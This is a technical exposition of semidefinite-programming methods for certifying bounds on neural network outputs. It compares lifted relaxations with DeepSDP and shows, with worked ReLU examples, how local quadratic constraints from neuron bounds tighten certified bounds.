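# Local quadratic constraints in semidefinite neural network verification

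## Network verification as a semidefinite program

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given set. The usual example is an image classifier, which can assign the wrong label after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. A network that withstands every known attack may still fail against a new one, so a verifier computes a certified bound, a number that the output provably cannot exceed for any input in the set.

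Verifiers trade accuracy against computing time. Those that use semidefinite programming (optimisation over symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues) are fairly accurate and fairly slow. Most of them are based on one of two formulations. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses a matrix of products of network variables. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) uses weighted sums of inequalities, in a program named DeepSDP. The two formulations are closely related, though this isn't obvious at first.

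### The verification problem

A feed-forward network with $\ell$ hidden layers computes

$$x^{k+1}=\varphi(W^kx^k+b^k)\quad (k=0,\dots,\ell-1),\qquad f(x^0)=W^\ell x^\ell+b^\ell,$$

where $x^0$ is the input, the $W^k$ are weight matrices and the $b^k$ are bias vectors. The activation function $\varphi$ acts on each entry separately, and the value that enters it is the neuron's pre-activation. The commonest activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\varphi(x)=\max(0,x)$.

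The permitted inputs usually form a box in which each coordinate differs by at most $\epsilon$ from a given starting point. The main alternatives are balls and ellipsoids, which suit random noise. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) uses an ellipsoid that contains the random input with probability $p$. Any region that provably encloses the ellipsoid's image under the network then contains the output with probability at least $p$.

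Given the input set $\mathcal X$ and a vector $c$, the problem is to maximize $c^\top f(x)$ over $x\in\mathcal X$. For a classifier, $c$ is chosen so that $c^\top f(x)$ is the score of one wrong class minus the score of the right class. If the maximum is negative for every wrong class, no permitted change to the input alters the predicted label.

Computing that maximum exactly is NP-hard. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verification is NP-complete, so exact verifiers take exponential time in the worst case. Fazlyab and colleagues compared methods on random ReLU networks with ten inputs, where the exact mixed-integer solver took an average of 0.04 seconds with one hidden layer and 26 seconds with two. They report no exact values for three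 or more layers.

A relaxation maximises the same objective over a larger set that is easier to search, so its maximum is at least the true worst case. The difference between the two is the relaxation gap. A negative certified bound therefore proves that the classifier is safe at that input, but a positive bound is inconclusive.

### Lifting products into a matrix

The activation functions are what makes the problem hard, since everything else in the network is linear. Raghunathan and colleagues replace a ReLU with pre-activation $x$ and output $z$ by three conditions:

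$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge x,\qquad z(z-x)=0.$$

The equation requires $z$ to be either $0$ or $x$, and the two inequalities require it to be the larger of the two, so the encoding is still exact. The interval $l\le x\le u$ can also be written as the quadratic constraint $(x-l)(u-x)\ge 0$, or equivalently $x^2\le(l+u)x-lu$.

Let $v$ be the vector containing the constant 1 and all the network variables, and let $Y=vv^\top$. The entries of $Y$ are 1, the variables, and their pairwise products, so every quadratic condition on the network is linear in the entries of $Y$. The matrix $Y$ has rank one, and the rank-one matrices do not form a convex set. The relaxation therefore drops the rank requirement and keeps only positive semidefiniteness, $Y\succeq 0$, which is where it loses exactness. The result is a semidefinite program called the lifted relaxation, and $Y$ is its lifted matrix.

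A single neuron is enough to produce a gap. Let $x$ range over $[-1,3]$ and suppose the quantity to bound is $z-\tfrac34x$. The true maximum is $\tfrac34$, which both endpoints attain. Write $Y[xz]$ for the entry that stands for the product $xz$, and so on. The program maximises $Y[z]-\tfrac34Y[x]$ subject to

$$Y[z]\ge0,\quad Y[z]\ge Y[x],\quad Y[z^2]=Y[xz],\quad Y[x^2]\le 2Y[x]+3,\quad Y\succeq0,$$

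with the top-left entry of $Y$ equal to 1. The following matrix, with rows and columns in the order $1,x,z$, satisfies all of it:

$$Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&\tfrac54\\[2pt]\tfrac12&4&\tfrac52\\[2pt]\tfrac54&\tfrac52&\tfrac52\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its objective value is $\tfrac54-\tfrac38=\tfrac78$, which is $\tfrac18$ too high. No actual neuron has these values, because the square of an input of $\tfrac12$ is $\tfrac14$, but the corresponding matrix entry is 4.

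Raghunathan and colleagues give a geometric reading that explains where the slack sits. Since $Y$ is positive semidefinite, its entries are dot products of vectors, one vector per variable. The condition $Y[z^2]=Y[xz]$ makes the vector for $z$ perpendicular to the difference between it and the vector for $x$, so it lies on a sphere whose diameter is the vector for $x$. The highest point of that sphere gives

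$$Y[z]\le\tfrac12\left(Y[x]+\sqrt{Y[x^2]}\right).$$

A lifted matrix with an inflated $Y[x^2]$ therefore permits an inflated output, and a constraint that holds $Y[x^2]$ down tightens the bound.

For a single neuron the semidefinite program is no better than a linear one, and often worse. Its advantage appears with several neurons, because $Y\succeq0$ couples them. A two-neuron network from the same paper makes the point. Let the inputs $s$ and $t$ each range over $[-1,1]$, let the pre-activations be $x_1=s+t$ and $x_2=s-t$, and maximise $z_1+z_2$. The true maximum is 2. In the lifted program,

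$$Y[x_1]+Y[x_2]=2Y[s]\le 2,\qquad Y[x_1^2]+Y[x_2^2]=2Y[s^2]+2Y[t^2]\le4,$$

so the two square roots in the sphere bound add up to at most $2\sqrt2$, and the certified bound is $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$. The two squares share one budget, and the program cannot inflate both of them fully.

For deeper networks, the matrix has a row and column for every neuron in every layer, and the three ReLU conditions apply to each neuron. Raghunathan and colleagues also restrict each hidden activation to an interval, so their method already includes constraints that hold only on a region.

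### The same program in multipliers

The same bound can also come from adding up inequalities. Here is a complete proof that $z-\tfrac34x$ never exceeds $\tfrac78$ for the single neuron above:

$$\tfrac78-\left(z-\tfrac34x\right)=\tfrac18(x+1)(3-x)-\tfrac12\,z(z-x)+\tfrac12\left(z-\tfrac12x-1\right)^2.$$

Expanding the right-hand side confirms the identity. On any real input in the interval, the first term is nonnegative, the second is zero and the third is a square, so the left-hand side is nonnegative. The numbers $\tfrac18$ and $-\tfrac12$ are multipliers, the weights on the two constraints. The first must be nonnegative because its constraint is an inequality, while the second can have either sign because its constraint is an equality.

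Control theorists call this argument the S-procedure, and Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas state it in general form in *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*. Let $g_1,\dots,g_m$ be quadratic functions that are nonnegative on every permitted run of the network, and let $g_0$ be the quadratic function to be proved nonnegative. If there are multipliers $\tau_i\ge 0$ such that $g_0-\sum_i\tau_ig_i$ has a positive semidefinite matrix, then $g_0$ is nonnegative on every permitted run. The converse also holds for one constraint if some point satisfies it strictly, but it can fail for more than one, so the S-procedure may fail to prove a true statement.

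DeepSDP applies this to a whole network. Let $v$ now collect the input, all the hidden activations and the constant 1. The program looks for multipliers that satisfy the matrix inequality

$$M_{\rm in}(P)+M_{\rm mid}(Q)+M_{\rm out}(S)\preceq0.$$

The matrix $P$ contains the multipliers of the input constraints, $Q$ contains those of the activation constraints, and $S$ encodes the claim $c^\top f(x)\le d$. The three maps rewrite each matrix in the coordinates of $v$. For a box input set, $v^\top M_{\rm in}(P)v$ equals $2\sum_i\gamma_i(x_i-l_i)(u_i-x_i)$ with nonnegative multipliers $\gamma_i$, and $v^\top M_{\rm out}(S)v$ equals $2(c^\top f(x)-d)$.

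A solution certifies the bound. For any permitted input $x$, let $v$ hold the values that result from running the network on $x$. Then $v^\top M_{\rm in}v\ge0$ and $v^\top M_{\rm mid}v\ge0$. The matrix inequality makes the sum of these two terms and $2(c^\top f(x)-d)$ at most zero, so $2(c^\top f(x)-d)\le0$.

The unknown $d$ enters linearly, so the solver can minimise it in the same program and return the best bound that these constraints can prove.

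If each product in the single-neuron identity is replaced by the matching entry of a feasible lifted matrix, the terms on the right stay nonnegative. The matrix's objective value is therefore at most the bound from any valid set of multipliers. In the example both equal $\tfrac78$, so neither can improve. Each constraint thus corresponds to a row of the lifted program and a multiplier in DeepSDP. Deleting the row amounts to fixing the multiplier at zero, and in exact arithmetic, adding a valid constraint never loosens the optimal bound. Brown and colleagues use this correspondence to rewrite DeepSDP row by row as a lifted program and compare it with competing methods.

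If the solver stops early, any multipliers that satisfy the matrix inequality still prove a bound, but a partly optimised lifted matrix does not.

### Constraints that hold for every pre-activation

The constraints on $\varphi$ determine how tight either program is. The table lists global constraints, which hold for every real pre-activation, whatever the input set. $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$ are the differences in $x$ and $z$ between two points on the graph of $\varphi$.

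| Property | Constraint | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | $(z-\alpha x)(z-\beta x)\le0$ | tanh, with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$ |
| Slope | $(\Delta z-\alpha\Delta x)(\Delta z-\beta\Delta x)\le0$ | sigmoid, with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$ |
| Boundedness | $(z-z_{\min})(z_{\max}-z)\ge0$ | tanh, between $-1$ and $1$ |
| ReLU | $z\ge0,\ z\ge x,\ z(z-x)=0$ | ReLU only |
| Pairwise | $(z_i-z_j)\big((z_i-z_j)-(x_i-x_j)\big)\le0$ | two ReLU neurons $i$ and $j$ |

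A sector is the area between two lines through a point, here the lines $z=\alpha x$ and $z=\beta x$ through the origin. The graph of ReLU lies on the edges of the sector with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$, so its sector constraint becomes an equation. The graph of tanh passes through the interior, so its constraint remains an inequality and the sector includes a large area away from the curve. The slope constraint limits the slope of the chord between any two points of the graph.

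The pairwise constraint is the slope constraint with two different neurons as the two points. It is valid because both neurons apply the same function, a fact that neuron-by-neuron constraints ignore. Fazlyab and colleagues give each pair its own nonnegative multiplier, which for $n$ neurons means $n(n-1)/2$ of them. For ReLU the constraint simplifies. Expand it, cancel the terms $z_i(z_i-x_i)$ and $z_j(z_j-x_j)$, which are zero, and what is left is

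$$z_i(z_j-x_j)+z_j(z_i-x_i)\ge0.$$

Each of the two products is nonnegative on a real network, but the constraint requires only that their sum be nonnegative. Brown and colleagues constrain each product separately when they translate DeepSDP, so their program is somewhat stronger than the original on this point.

In Fazlyab and colleagues' experiments, dropping the pairs within a layer did not loosen the bounds, but the pairs across layers were very effective in deeper networks. Most individual pairs were still redundant, and Fazlyab and colleagues left open how to tell in advance which ones matter.

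Other global constraints for ReLU use the fact that $z$ and $z-x$ are nonnegative for every neuron, so all products of such terms are nonnegative too. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) builds quadratic constraints from these properties and from the fact that scaling the input by a positive number scales the output equally. In the two-neuron network, the unique optimal lifted matrix, which yields $1+\sqrt2$, satisfies the pairwise constraint but gives $(z_1-x_1)(z_2-x_2)$ the value $(1-\sqrt2)/2\approx-0.21$, which no real network can produce. Requiring this product to be nonnegative uses no information about the region, yet it excludes the matrix and lowers the certified bound below 2.41.

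*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) characterizes all the quadratic constraints without constant or linear terms that hold for a layer of $n$ ReLU neurons. When the sign of every pre-activation is fixed, the layer is linear, and a candidate constraint becomes a quadratic form in the absolute values of the pre-activations. The constraint is valid exactly when this form is copositive, meaning nonnegative for all nonnegative arguments, for each of the $2^n$ sign patterns. Only the ReLU layer and its mirror image $\min(x,0)$ satisfy every valid constraint of this kind. No such constraint can exclude the mirror image, because changing the sign of both the pre-activations $x$ and the outputs $z$ leaves every product the same, but the linear constraint $z\ge0$ does exclude it.

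A verifier cannot use the complete list directly, because even twenty neurons have over a million sign patterns. Vahedi Noori and colleagues instead use a tractable approximation of copositivity. Still, omitting global constraints can make a relaxation much looser. Brown and colleagues tested 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons. Their relaxation required every product of nonnegative variables to be nonnegative, and it was often exact. When they removed that requirement, the relative errors ranged from 243 to 51,000. These networks are tiny, but the result is a reason for caution when comparing verifiers, because a large gap may come from a missing global constraint, and a local constraint that closes the gap may only be making up for the omission.

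### Neuron bounds

Constraints that hold only on a region need a description of the region, and the usual one is a pair of neuron bounds: a lower and an upper limit on each pre-activation over the permitted inputs. Interval bound propagation is the cheapest way to get them. Split the weight matrix into its positive part $W_+$ and its negative part $W_-$. If the inputs to a layer lie between $l$ and $u$, its pre-activations lie between

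$$W_+l+W_-u+b\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_+u+W_-l+b.$$

Apply the activation function to both ends, which is legitimate for any increasing function, and pass the result to the next layer.

In the two-neuron network, $s$ and $t$ lie in $[-1,1]$, so the pre-activations $s+t$ and $s-t$ both get the interval $[-2,2]$. After the ReLU both outputs lie in $[0,2]$, so interval propagation bounds $z_1+z_2$ by 4, twice the true maximum. The bound is loose because the first neuron reaches 2 only when $t=1$ and the second only when $t=-1$, but interval propagation treats the two outputs as independent. A later neuron with pre-activation $z_1-z_2+\tfrac12$ would get $[-1.5,2.5]$, which is its exact range. How loose the intervals are depends on the weights, and the looseness tends to accumulate with depth.

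### Linear relaxations

The usual comparison for a semidefinite verifier is a linear relaxation. If neuron bounds show that $x$ lies in $[l,u]$ with $l<0<u$, the ReLU graph lies inside the triangle with sides $z\ge0$, $z\ge x$ and

$$z\le\frac{u}{u-l}(x-l).$$

Replacing the activation functions with these inequalities turns bounding the output into a linear program. Verifiers in the CROWN family, named after a method that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, bound the output without solving a linear program. They choose one upper and one lower line per neuron and substitute them backwards, layer by layer, until only a linear function of the input remains. The maximum of this function over a box has a closed form. In the two-neuron network, the upper lines are $z_1\le\tfrac12(s+t+2)$ and $z_2\le\tfrac12(s-t+2)$, which sum to $s+2$, and this is at most 3. Later members of the family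 tune the slopes of the lines or split neurons into cases.

For the same small network, interval propagation certifies an upper bound of 4, the linear relaxation 3 and the lifted relaxation 2.41, while the true maximum is 2. The gap between linear and semidefinite bounds can grow with network size. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for one layer of $m$ neurons with $d$ inputs in $[-1,1]$ and random weights of $\pm1$, where the objective is the sum of the outputs. The linear bound is at least $md/2$, while the semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times $m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m$.

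They also tested an adversarially trained four-layer network for handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. Both relaxations used the same interval bounds on the hidden neurons. The linear program certified none of the 1,000 test images. The semidefinite program left 18 percent uncertified, and an attack succeeded on 9 percent, so the true share of vulnerable images lies between those two figures. Across their experiments, the semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image and the linear program about 5.

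Fazlyab and colleagues compared average upper bounds over 100 random networks at each depth:

| Hidden layers | Exact | DeepSDP | Lifted relaxation | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 |

The linear bounds quickly loosen relative to the semidefinite ones as depth grows, but they took negligible time to compute, while DeepSDP took 165 seconds at five layers. The smaller difference between the two semidefinite columns is harder to interpret. DeepSDP can use pairwise constraints that the lifted relaxation lacks, but the two programs also use their neuron bounds differently, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

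## What a local constraint is and how it can tighten the bound

A global constraint has to hold at every real pre-activation, including values that no permitted input can produce. If a neuron only ever receives values between $-0.5$ and $1.5$, its behaviour at $-40$ doesn't affect the output. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the observation that the input set and the weights determine the range of each pre-activation, so only a bounded piece of each activation graph needs describing. A local constraint describes such a piece and may be false everywhere else.

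### Definition and soundness

Collect the pre-activations of a layer, or of the whole network, in a vector $x$, and let $R$ be a region in the space where $x$ lives. A symmetric matrix $Q$ defines a local constraint on $R$ if

$$\begin{pmatrix}x\\ \varphi(x)\\ 1\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} Q\begin{pmatrix}x\\ \varphi(x)\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\ge 0\qquad\text{for all }x\in R.$$

When $R$ is the whole space, this is Fazlyab and colleagues' definition of a global constraint. The constant 1 in the vector lets linear conditions such as $z\ge0$ take the same form as quadratic ones.

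Shrinking $R$ leaves fewer points at which the constraint defined by $Q$ must hold, so the set of admissible matrices grows. Every global constraint is therefore also valid locally, but a local constraint may not hold globally. For example, the inequality $z\le\tfrac34(x+1)$ holds for a ReLU when $x$ is in $[-1,3]$ and fails everywhere else. A program that admits local constraints still has all the global ones, so its optimal bound is at least as tight. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) calls local constraints weaker than global ones and leaves them out because they need more assumptions about the input set and the activation function. "Weaker" is correct in the sense that a local constraint covers fewer points, but it is misleading about the certified bound.

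The price is a condition to check. Write $x(x^0)$ for the pre-activations that result from running the network on the input $x^0$. A local constraint on $R$ is sound if

$$x(x^0)\in R\qquad\text{for every permitted input }x^0.$$

The S-procedure requires each constraint to be nonnegative only at actual runs of the network, so a local constraint needs to hold only on a region $R$ that contains every reachable pre-activation. Making $R larger than the reachable set can loosen the bound but keeps it valid, whereas leaving out reachable pre-activations can make the bound invalid. Running the network on many sample inputs and recording the extremes is therefore not a safe way to find $R$, because the samples may miss the worst input. Interval bound propagation is safe because it uses the region for one layer to prove that the next layer's region contains all reachable values.

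A proved region also belongs to one input set. A verifier that moves on to another image, or to a larger $\epsilon$, has to compute new regions, whereas the global constraints carry over unchanged. (Fazlyab and colleagues use the same letter for the input set and for the region of a local constraint, but the second is a set of pre-activations.)

### Input constraints and local robustness

*Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) treats the input as layer 0 and gives every layer the same kind of constraint, equivalent to $(x-l)(u-x)\ge0$ for each entry, so the input box and the bounds on hidden neurons have the same algebraic form. But the input box is part of the verification problem. Without it, the program bounds the network over all real inputs, where there is usually no finite bound. A bound on a hidden neuron follows from the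 input box and the network, so a verifier can drop it and still be solving the same problem. A "global-only" program therefore keeps the input constraints and uses only global constraints on the activation functions.

Local robustness is different from a local constraint. A classifier is locally robust at an image if no permitted change to the image changes the label. This is a claim about the output that the verifier tries to prove, and it can sometimes do so using only global constraints.

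### Why a redundant bound can help

Adding bounds on the hidden neurons can tighten the bound from the semidefinite relaxation, even though they follow from the weights and the input set and so exclude nothing in the exact problem.

A valid constraint is redundant in the exact problem. Let $F$ be the set of matrices $vv^\top$ that come from actual runs of the network on permitted inputs. The objective is linear in the matrix entries, so its maximum over $F$ is also its maximum over all weighted averages of members of $F$. A valid constraint holds on $F$, and hence on the averages, so it cannot lower this maximum. Brown and colleagues formulate ReLU network verification exactly as a convex problem, a completely positive program, whose matrices are similar averages, built from nonnegative vectors. Adding implied neuron bounds to that program would not change its answer. However, an exact formulation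 is as hard to solve as the original problem.

The semidefinite program optimises over a set that contains the averages and usually other matrices too. These other matrices cause the relaxation gap, and an implied constraint may exclude some of them.

The weights and the input box often already imply the neuron bounds, in the sense that every feasible lifted matrix satisfies $l\le Y[x]\le u$. The useful form of the bound, however, is $(x-l)(u-x)\ge0$, which is the product of two inequalities. A multiplier proof adds up the program's constraints with constant weights and then adds squares. It cannot multiply one derived inequality by another, so it can use the product only if the product is added to the program as a constraint.

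### The second moment of a pre-activation

Any positive semidefinite matrix with a 1 in its top-left corner is the matrix of means and second moments of some random vector, so we can read the lifted matrix this way. For a neuron with pre-activation $x$ and output $z$, $a=Y[x]$ is the mean of $x$ and $X=Y[x^2]$ is its second moment. The random vector only has to satisfy the constraints on average, so it need not behave like the network.

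The condition $Y[z^2]=Y[xz]$ gives

$$Y\!\left[\left(z-\tfrac12x\right)^2\right]=Y[z^2]-Y[xz]+\tfrac14X=\tfrac14X.$$

The square of a mean is at most the mean of the square, so $\left(Y[z]-\tfrac12a\right)^2\le\tfrac14X$, and therefore

$$Y[z]\le\tfrac12\left(a+\sqrt X\right).$$

This is the sphere bound of Raghunathan and colleagues, derived without the geometric argument. The value $z=\tfrac12(x+\sqrt X)$ attains the bound and satisfies all three ReLU conditions on average, so the program can replace the ReLU with a straight line of slope one half.

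The correct output at $a$ is $\tfrac12(a+|a|)$, so the error is at most

$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt X-|a|\right).$$

The error vanishes exactly when $X=a^2$, that is, when the pre-activation has no variance. The conditions $Y[z]\ge0$ and $Y[z]\ge a$ keep the output at or above its correct value, so the error can loosen the bound only where the objective increases with $z$.

An interval caps the second moment: $X\le(l+u)a-lu$. Subtracting $a^2$ from both sides turns this into a cap on the variance,

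$$X-a^2\le(u-a)(a-l).$$

At either end of the interval $[-r,r]$, the variance must be zero and so is the error. In the middle, the error can be as large as $r/2$, so halving the width of the interval halves this maximum.

A certified bound can be tight even when the error at a neuron is positive. Suppose we maximise $z-\tfrac12x$ over $x\in[-1,1]$. At $a=0$ and $X=1$, the error and the objective are both $\tfrac12$. This is also the true maximum, attained at both $x=1$ and $x=-1$, and the lifted matrix has the same objective value as an average of these two runs. The error loosens the bound when it lets the program reach a higher objective value than any average of real runs can.

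*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* points out that the three global conditions already describe the graph of a single ReLU neuron exactly. The paper therefore looks for improvement in tighter neuron bounds and in constraints that couple several neurons. The formula above is consistent with that choice, because an interval on a ReLU's pre-activation limits how far the pre-activation can spread around its mean but doesn't describe the kink any better.

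### A worked example

Let $x$ range over $[-1,1]$ and define

$$p=\max(0,x),\quad q=\max(0,-x),\quad h=p+q-\tfrac12,\quad z=\max(0,h),$$

with output $z-h$. Since $p+q=|x|$, the last neuron receives $h=|x|-\tfrac12$. The output is $\tfrac12-|x|$ when $|x|<\tfrac12$ and zero otherwise, so its true maximum is $0.5$, at $x=0$.

Take first the global-only program with the three ReLU conditions for each neuron and the input box, $Y[x^2]\le1$. The conditions $Y[p^2]=Y[px]$ and $Y[q^2]=-Y[qx]$ imply

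$$Y[(p+q)^2]=Y[x^2]-Y[(p-q-x)^2]\le1.$$

Write $m$ for the mean of $p+q$, which is at least zero. Then $h$ has mean $a=m-\tfrac12$ and second moment at most $\tfrac54-m$. By the formula for a single neuron, the mean of $z-h$ is at most

$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt X-a\right)\le\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\tfrac54-m}+\tfrac12-m\right).$$

The right-hand side falls as $m$ grows, so it is largest at $m=0$, where it equals $(1+\sqrt5)/4\approx0.809$.

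A feasible lifted matrix attains this value. In it, $x$, $p$ and $q$ all have mean zero, and

$$Y[x^2]=1,\quad Y[p^2]=Y[q^2]=\tfrac12,\quad Y[px]=\tfrac12,\quad Y[qx]=-\tfrac12,\quad Y[pq]=0.$$

No real ReLU output can behave like this, because a quantity that is never negative and has mean zero must always be zero, which makes its second moment zero too. But the program requires $p$ to be nonnegative only on average. As a result, $h$ has mean $-\tfrac12$ and second moment $\tfrac54$, five times what it would be if $h$ were always $-\tfrac12$.

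Now add neuron bounds. Interval propagation puts $p$ and $q$ in $[0,1]$ and hence $h$ in $[-0.5,1.5]$. The new constraint is $Y[h^2]\le a+\tfrac34$. At $a=-\tfrac12$ this allows a second moment of only $\tfrac14$, so the matrix above is no longer feasible. The certified bound becomes the maximum of

$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{a+\tfrac34}-a\right)\quad\text{for }a\ge-\tfrac12.$$

The derivative of this function is zero at $a=-\tfrac12$ and negative beyond it, so the maximum is $0.5$ and the gap is gone. In terms of multipliers, the whole proof is one identity:

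$$\tfrac12-(z-h)=\tfrac12\left(h+\tfrac12\right)\left(\tfrac32-h\right)-2z(z-h)+\tfrac12\left(h+\tfrac12-2z\right)^2.$$

Neither $x$ nor the first layer appears in it. Everything the proof needs to know about them is in the interval for $h$.

The propagated interval is twice as wide as the exact range of $h$, which is $[-0.5,0.5]$. The global-only program already restricts the mean $Y[h]$ to that exact range, because $m$ lies between 0 and 1. Adding the propagated interval as two linear inequalities would therefore change nothing, but adding it in quadratic form closes a gap of $0.309$.

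Raghunathan and colleagues put their intervals on the outputs of neurons rather than on the pre-activations, which works equally well here. The constraints $Y[p^2]\le Y[p]$ and $Y[q^2]\le Y[q]$ give $Y[(p+q)^2]\le2m$, so $Y[h^2]\le a+\tfrac34$ as before.

In the same example, an unsound region can produce a false bound. Suppose someone estimates the range of $h$ from sample inputs that all happen to satisfy $|x|\ge\tfrac14$, and gets $[-0.25,0.5]$. The program then gives a bound of $0.25$, with no sign of a problem in the solver's output, but the network returns $0.5$ at $x=0$.

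### How the error grows with depth

The first layer of this example produced an impossible combination of mean and second moment, and the second layer turned it into a loose bound. The same can happen with one neuron per layer. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) considers $\max(0,\max(0,x))$, which equals a single ReLU but has a different relaxation.

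The objective here is to maximise a ReLU network's output minus $\tfrac12x$ over $x\in[-1,1]$. The true maximum is $0.5$, and the semidefinite program finds it when the network has one ReLU. With two ReLUs in sequence, the certified bound rises to $1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$. The optimal matrix gives the first ReLU's output a mean of zero and a second moment of $\tfrac12$. Adding the interval $[0,1]$ for that output excludes this matrix and lowers the bound to $0.625$. To get back to $0.5$, the verifier can use the fact that the second ReLU's input is never negative, so its output equals its input.

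Zhang studies the slightly different problem of finding the smallest change to an input that brings the network's output within a distance $\rho$ of a chosen target. His relaxation has the ReLU conditions but no neuron bounds. He proves that it is exact for one hidden layer under certain conditions. For a single neuron with target 1 and starting input $\hat x$, for instance, the relaxation is loose only if $\hat x\le0$ and $1/(1+|\hat x|)\le\rho<1$. For several layers, he argues that the relaxation is usually loose, except in the trivial case where $\rho$ is so large that no change is needed.

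His experiments are consistent with this. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, the relaxation was exact in up to 100 percent of cases when he kept only the first layer, and in none with two or more layers. However, a relaxation can be inexact and still be tight enough to certify an image. Zhang's solver for this network may also miss an exact solution, although in his experience it rarely did. He did not repeat the test with neuron bounds, so the results show that global conditions on single neurons work less well as depth increases, but not how much of the lost tightness the bounds would recover.

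In a more direct comparison, Raghunathan and colleagues removed the interval constraints on the hidden layers and left the rest of their program unchanged. It then failed to certify more than 90 percent of the test images. The comparison makes sense only for their one network with several hidden layers, because the program needs no interval for the last hidden layer. On that network, the full program left 18 percent uncertified. This is a large effect for bounds as crude as those from interval propagation. However, they report the result only in a remark, without exact figures. Their program also contains no products of terms from different neurons, so better global constraints could have provided some of the benefit instead.

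### How far global constraints can go

In the worked example, they could have done the whole job. Let $t=z-h$, which is the output of the network and is never negative. Since $tz=0$ and $h=p+q-\tfrac12$,

$$Y[t^2]=-Y[th]=\tfrac12Y[t]-Y[tp]-Y[tq].$$

The quantities $t$, $p$ and $q$ are nonnegative for every real $x$, so $tp\ge0$ and $tq\ge0$ are valid global constraints. Adding them gives $Y[t]^2\le Y[t^2]\le\tfrac12Y[t]$, and the certified bound is again $0.5$. This argument doesn't use the input box. Thus $0.809$ is the limit of constraints on single neurons, not of global constraints in general.

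DeepSDP's pairwise constraints would not have been enough, because each bounds only the sum of two such products, and the matrix that attains $0.809$ satisfies all of them.

Every pair of ReLU neurons has four products of this kind, because each neuron contributes two nonnegative terms, $z$ and $z-x$. The multi-layer network of Raghunathan and colleagues has 350 hidden neurons, so there are 244,300 such products but only 350 intervals. This is a good practical reason to prefer intervals even where products would tighten the bound equally well.

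To see what no global constraint can do, one needs all of them. Vahedi Noori and colleagues supply the list for constraints without constant or linear terms. Let $M$ be the matrix of a candidate constraint on the pre-activations $x$ and outputs $z$ of $n$ ReLU neurons. For a diagonal matrix $D$ of signs $\pm1$, the pre-activations with those signs are $x=D|x|$ and the outputs are $z=\tfrac12(I+D)|x|$. Substituting these gives a quadratic form in $|x|$ with matrix

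$$M_D=\begin{pmatrix}D\\ \tfrac12(I+D)\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}M\begin{pmatrix}D\\ \tfrac12(I+D)\end{pmatrix}.$$

All $2^n$ of these matrices must be copositive. If one is not, some nonnegative vector makes its quadratic form negative, and the corresponding $x$ violates the constraint.

The list is complete for constraints of this type, but it omits affine constraints such as $z\ge0$ because the vector that multiplies $M$ on both sides has no constant entry. The same argument works if we include the constant 1 alongside $|x|$ as another nonnegative quantity. Each $M_D$ then gains a row and a column, and the resulting list also covers affine constraints.

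With a single neuron the conditions are easy to write out. A constraint $\alpha x^2+2\beta xz+\gamma z^2\ge0$ is valid exactly when $\alpha\ge0$ and $\alpha+2\beta+\gamma\ge0$. Since $xz=z^2$, its left-hand side equals

$$\alpha(x-z)^2+(\alpha+2\beta+\gamma)z^2,$$

and every positive semidefinite lifted matrix makes this nonnegative anyway. The same is true of the longer list with affine terms, once $z\ge0$ and $z\ge x$ are in the program. For one neuron, then, the three familiar ReLU conditions leave nothing global to add.

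For many neurons, more constraints can be added, but they are hard to use because deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore require each $M_D$ to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with nonnegative entries. This is sufficient for copositivity, but necessary only for up to four neurons. The number of conditions remains $2^n$.

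A smaller set consists of the equation $z(z-x)=0$ for each neuron and the constraints that follow from the nonnegativity of $z$ and $z-x$, including all their products. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that slope constraints between neurons add nothing to this set. They also compared it with the full list on a feedback system with four ReLU neurons, in which a parameter scales the influence of the neurons. They could prove stability for values up to about 0.70 with the smaller set and up to about 1.10 with the full list, so global constraints outside the smaller set can strengthen the result. But this is a small control theory problem with no input box. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026), a later paper in the same line of work, is also about the stability and performance of recurrent networks. Neither result shows how much the full list would improve a certified bound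 for a classifier.

Global constraints cannot close some gaps, however many neurons there are. For the single ReLU with $x\in[-1,3]$, the certified bound on $z-\tfrac34x$ was $\tfrac78$ instead of $\tfrac34$. The entries of the lifted matrix behind that bound are the moments of an actual ReLU whose pre-activation is $2$ with probability $\tfrac58$ and $-2$ with probability $\tfrac38$. Both points lie on the ReLU graph, so every global constraint holds at both of them. It therefore also holds for their weighted average, which is this matrix, so no global constraint can exclude it.

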